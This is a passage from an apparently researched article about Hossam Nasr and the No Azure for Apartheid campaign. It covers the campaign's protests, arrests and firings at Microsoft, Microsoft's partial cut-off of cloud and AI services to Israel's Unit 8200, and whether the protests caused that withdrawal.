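Nasr's argument rests on his belief that working for Microsoft made him a participant. He said on Democracy Now! that he could not stay silent while his labor helped "facilitate a genocide" and his taxes paid for it. Israel categorically rejects the charge of genocide, as Bishop noted, and someone who agrees with Israel will reject much of Nasr's argument too. But a person could object to building an archive of a whole population's phone calls without accepting that charge. Taxes are a weaker reason for Microsoft's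 workers in particular to act, because the same point applies to every American taxpayer. Their labor connects them more closely to what the company sells and gives them some power to withhold it.

The campaign cites precedents to answer the worry that withdrawal is unrealistic. In the same interview with Arria, Mohamed listed the South African divestment, Microsoft's halt to sales in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and its exit from an investment in an Israeli surveillance start-up. The two Microsoft cases suggest that the company can leave a market or give up an investment under political pressure. But when Microsoft halted sales in Russia, the American government was also imposing sanctions there, whereas dropping the Israeli military would mean turning away a close American ally.

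## Protests, arrests and Microsoft's partial withdrawal of services

Nasr assumed that Microsoft had fired him partly to scare other workers away from the campaign. He told Alvarez that he put more effort into organizing afterward so that the firing would have the opposite effect. He also no longer had a job to lose. From March 2025 the campaign repeatedly interrupted Microsoft events, and that August it moved its protests to the company's headquarters, where police arrested Nasr twice.

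### Interrupting Microsoft's events

An early protest targeted a party for Microsoft's 50th anniversary that GeekWire held at Seattle's Town Hall in March. About 50 protesters gathered outside and blocked traffic. Inside, three people stood up at different times to protest during talks by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its former chief executive, Steve Ballmer, and had to leave. GeekWire's *Microsoft@50 recap* names Nasr and Abdo Mohamed as organizers but does not identify the three who protested inside.

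The campaign drew far more attention on April 4, at Microsoft's anniversary celebration. Two engineers, Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal, had decided to leave the company over its ties to Israel and had contacted the campaign. They drove to the Redmond campus together and then pretended not to know each other, according to Day and Ford's Bloomberg report, *Microsoft asked FBI for help tracking Palestinian protests*. Aboussad interrupted Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, and threw a keffiyeh, a scarf that symbolizes support for Palestinians, onto the stage. Suleyman paused and replied, "Thank you for your protest, I hear you" (Fortune, 2025). About 90 minutes later, Agrawal disrupted a panel with all three chief executives in Microsoft's history. Microsoft dismissed Aboussad the following Monday, and Agrawal also lost her job.

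Security was much tighter at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, which opened at the Seattle Convention Center on May 19. The center closed normally public areas, installed airport-style screening and banned clothes and signs representing "activist groups". Despite this, Joe Lopez, a 26-year-old Microsoft engineer, stood on his chair during Nadella's opening speech and accused him of war crimes. Microsoft fired Lopez that evening. A Palestinian employee interrupted another keynote the next day.

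On May 21, Nasr himself disrupted a session where Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, was speaking. He accused her of "whitewashing the crimes of Microsoft in Palestine", according to CTech's *Microsoft blocks internal emails containing “Palestine,” “Gaza,” and “genocide” amid employee protests*. As he left the room, another former employee stood up and waved Palestinian flags.

According to Day and Ford, the campaign was making use of people who already planned to leave Microsoft. Aboussad, Agrawal and Lopez had all decided to leave before their protests. The campaign therefore avoided the kind of loss its counterpart at Google suffered in 2024, when Google fired dozens of workers who might have preferred to stay. But it still lost a supporter inside Microsoft with each protest, so it had to keep finding new ones. The protests seem to have helped it recruit. Lopez told Alvarez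 that watching Aboussad and Agrawal made him look more closely at Microsoft's contracts, and he then wrote to the campaign on Instagram.

### The email filter and the FBI

During the week of Build, Microsoft began blocking employees' emails that contained words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" and "genocide". The company said people had sent political emails to tens of thousands of colleagues, and that it wanted to spare those who had not opted in to such discussions.

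Employers commonly want this, but Microsoft could have achieved it by limiting the number of recipients, without singling out a subject. According to the campaign, the filter affected dozens of employees and let through messages containing "Israel". Microsoft may simply have picked words from the emails it was trying to stop. Even so, a Palestinian employee could have trouble naming Palestine in an email while an Israeli colleague could write freely about Israel. Nisreen Jaradat, the longtime employee who had tried to raise concerns internally since 2021, got around the filter and sent a mass email in protest. Microsoft suspended her for about six weeks and then reinstated her.

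In April, a few weeks after the anniversary protest, a Microsoft director of investigations had already emailed the FBI to ask for any intelligence on pro-Palestinian protests that might target the company. According to Day and Ford, who saw the email, the director wrote that Nasr in particular "has been quite active in his posts targeting Microsoft". The email supports Nasr's statement that Microsoft named him to the FBI.

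Smith later confirmed that a member of the security staff had written to the local FBI office, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith reclaims his office*. He said the employee was asking whether the bureau knew of protests planned around Seattle. Microsoft had some reason to worry, since protesters had shut down a freeway near the convention center the year before. But the quoted passage is about Nasr's posts and mentions no threat or crime. The FBI declined to discuss any contact with Microsoft, and there is no public sign that it investigated Nasr.

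As an immigrant, Nasr had more to fear from a federal agency's attention than most of his colleagues did. When asked that September whether he worried about being deported to Egypt, he told Democracy Now! that it was "definitely a possibility".

### The encampment

By August, Nasr and other organizers felt they had to escalate. He said in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Protest at Microsoft HQ targets alleged ties to Israeli military operations* that Microsoft had not responded adequately to the campaign. He told Alvarez that their model was the student encampments, which he credits with creating a "deep crisis" for universities and rallying the wider movement for Palestine. He wanted workers to do the same at the executives' offices and homes, to make the Israeli contracts too much trouble to keep.

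On August 19 the protesters pitched tents on a plaza at the Redmond headquarters and declared it a "liberated zone". Nasr took a microphone and asked "friends and colleagues" to look up from their lunches and join him. Nobody seems to have joined. Day and Ford describe a few people clapping, others booing and one man yelling, "Shame on Hamas." When a police officer threatened to arrest the group for trespassing, the protesters moved to a public sidewalk and later went home.

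They came back the next day, poured red paint on the Microsoft sign and blocked a pedestrian bridge with tables and chairs. A reporter for The Real News Network, an outlet sympathetic to the campaign, confirmed that police ordered them several times to leave. Officers then broke up the encampment and arrested Nasr and others. Police reported 18 arrests on allegations of trespassing, malicious mischief, resisting arrest and obstruction (KIRO 7, 2025). The number was probably 20, the count given by both the campaign and Microsoft, which released a statement the following day.

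Nasr said officers "violently tackled" him. He also said he hurt his shoulder when they put him in a police vehicle without a seatbelt and the driver braked hard, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft calls protest that led to 20 arrests a destructive act*. Nobody has independently confirmed his injury. Police had announced that nobody reported any injuries, but GeekWire's reporters saw large welts on another protester, who said officers had shot him in the back with pepper balls. Police confirmed using pepper balls.

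Microsoft called the protest destructive and aggressive. It released surveillance video in which protesters try to enclose a police officer with a portable fence and confront a DJ at a farmers' market for employees, which had to close. The company said that some of those arrested had fake company badges and that only four of the 20 were current or former employees. The paint and the closed market support Microsoft's complaint about damage and disruption. The small number of employees also weakens the comparison with student encampments, since a university can't easily dismiss its own students as outsiders.

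### The sit-in at Brad Smith's office

On August 24 protesters in kayaks gathered on Lake Washington near the homes of Nadella and Smith. Two days later Nasr and six others entered the building where Microsoft's top executives work and occupied Smith's office. They streamed the sit-in live, pushed furniture against the door and demanded talks with the company's leaders. Police removed and arrested all seven on charges that included trespassing and obstruction. This time most of the group came from Microsoft. Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli were current employees, and Nasr, Agrawal and Lopez were former ones, according to The Verge's *Microsoft fires two employee protesters who occupied its president's office*.

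Outside, Jaradat and others carried an 18-foot scroll with the names of workers who had signed the campaign's petition. Hattle said the campaign had sent the petition to every Microsoft executive in May and received no answer. The petition had more than 2,000 signatures, equal to about 1% of Microsoft's workforce. One member told Day and Ford that about 200 current and former employees regularly helped the campaign. Microsoft was right that the protesters did not speak for most of its workers, but the campaign did have support inside the company.

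At a press conference in the office that afternoon, Smith said the group had locked other people out and left phones hidden under the furniture as crude listening devices. The protesters said the phones had fallen out of their pockets during the arrests. GeekWire's *Protesters deny planting listening devices inside Microsoft exec’s office* quotes Nasr as saying, "If anything, we would like our phones back, please." Seven people dragged out of a room could easily drop their phones, and Microsoft has not published evidence that the phones were recording.

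Nasr also called the sit-in "completely nonviolent". No one reported that the protesters hurt anybody, but barricading a door and refusing to leave would worry people who work in the building, whatever the intent. Microsoft fired Hattle and Fameli the next day, citing the "break-in". By the end of the week it had fired two more workers, including Jaradat, over demonstrations that it said "created significant safety concerns".

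Smith said people were free to protest in public places, even "in a kayak on a public lake outside my house". But Nasr said that in the same week as the sit-in, he and a few other former workers were followed while handing out flyers on public property near the campus. By his count, at least eight security workers followed them, three police cars came, and a drone hovered overhead.

It is unclear what became of the charges from either arrest. No trial or conviction of Nasr is publicly known.

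### What Microsoft cut off

Microsoft had announced a new review of its Israeli business on August 15, four days before the encampment. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look into The Guardian's report on the stored phone calls. On September 25, with the review still under way, Smith told employees that Microsoft had shut off some services to one unit of Israel's Defense Ministry.

The decision covered specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but The Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. He said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A month earlier, he had said this work made up the "vast majority" of what the company did for the Israeli military, but acknowledged that the military also used Azure to store and process data.

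The unit may not have lost much, because Microsoft can refuse to host its archive of intercepted calls but can't make the military delete it. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

Nasr called the decision "a significant win" and said Microsoft was the first American technology company to withdraw services from the Israeli military. He also called it "only a partial win", since Unit 8200 had lost some services while the air force, the navy and ground units remained customers. He said Unit 8200 was perhaps the most intrusive of Microsoft's military customers but "probably not the most deadly". He compared Microsoft to a knife maker who learns that a buyer is killing children and stops selling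 "one of my knives to only one of your limbs". People who reject his view of the war will find the comparison unfair, but he described the scope of the decision accurately.

### The end of the inquiry

Nasr kept protesting after the decision, including at the Ignite conference that November. In December, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well its human rights checks work, as reported in The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

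Microsoft closed the inquiry on June 4, 2026, with a five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington had finished its work after the September announcement, and its factual findings "remain the same". The Defense Ministry is still a customer, and Microsoft supplies it with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI, including language translation.

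Most of the changes Microsoft announced concern how it will handle such customers. It is revising the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and it will periodically review whether its rules still fit a project whose scope or political setting has changed. Another measure deals with employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) explains why this mattered, citing sources who said the inquiry had examined whether some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli military. Microsoft's summary does not mention that the head of the Israeli subsidiary and several other managers were leaving or had left.

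The company also promised employees clearer guidance on its rules and pointed to a reporting channel it had opened the previous fall. Any employee can use it, anonymously or by name, to report technology they think breaks company policy. This partly addresses the workers' old complaint that using the proper channels produced no results. Its effectiveness will depend on what Microsoft does with the reports, and the summary has no figures on how many the company has received or acted on.

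None of this met the campaign's main demand, an end to the Israeli contracts. Microsoft announced the changes just after campaign members had protested at that year's Build in San Francisco. It was their third year in a row protesting at Build, according to The Arab Daily News' *No Azure for Apartheid* (2026). It is unclear whether Nasr took part.

### Did the protests cause the withdrawal?

Nasr told Democracy Now! that organizing was "the only reason" Microsoft had investigated itself or cut anything off. In August 2026, a year after the encampment, he called the withdrawal "validation that direct action works" in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Microsoft president Brad Smith says such protests are "not necessary in order to get us to pay attention".

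The dates support Nasr's account most strongly for the first review. Microsoft published the results, which cleared the company, on May 15, 2025, after two months of disruptions and four days before its Build conference. Day and Ford describe the statement as part of Microsoft's preparations for the conference. The protests probably influenced the timing, though Microsoft had also been under pressure from press reports on the contracts since January.

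Nasr's claim is weaker for the August review. Microsoft announced the review nine days after The Guardian's article and gave the article as its reason. The encampment and the sit-in came later, so they can't have caused it. Nasr argues that Microsoft was trying to prevent protests it expected, as he believes it had in May. That's possible, since the company was watching the campaign closely, but there is no evidence that it knew about the encampment in advance, and the article is enough to explain the review.

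The September decision came a month after the sit-in, so either the protest or the reporting could have prompted it, but its content suggests the reporting did. Microsoft withdrew services connected to the surveillance The Guardian had described and kept nearly everything else the campaign objected to. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information Microsoft could not get without opening a customer's files. He also had an obvious reason not to credit people who had just barricaded his office, since doing so would have encouraged others to try it.

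The campaign petitioned and protested for more than a year before August 2025, but Microsoft is not known to have withdrawn any services in that time. The Guardian then reported a specific breach of Microsoft's terms, and the company acted within two months. The later protests at Ignite and Build had no comparable revelation to draw on, and no further withdrawal is known to have followed them. The protests alone were not enough, and the reporting was probably necessary.

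The protests may still have made the reporting on Unit 8200 harder to ignore. Nearly all the top-ranked questions that employees submitted for a company-wide meeting in May 2025 were about Israel, and some campaign members said they had started reading about the subject only after seeing colleagues demonstrate. In explaining why it investigated, Microsoft mentions concerns from employees and shareholders as well as the press reports. An article about Unit 8200 would have embarrassed the company in any case, but employees had already been arguing about Israel for months when it appeared.

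Nasr's confidence adds little to this evidence because he counts almost any response from Microsoft as a sign of success. "If we're not facing repression, we're not challenging them enough," he said. He believes the company's crackdowns prove that it is scared and that its reviews show the campaign is working.

If its protests persuaded anyone inside Microsoft to talk to reporters, the campaign could deserve more credit for the partial withdrawal of services than the dates suggest. None of the Microsoft sources for The Guardian's article has publicly said why they came forward.
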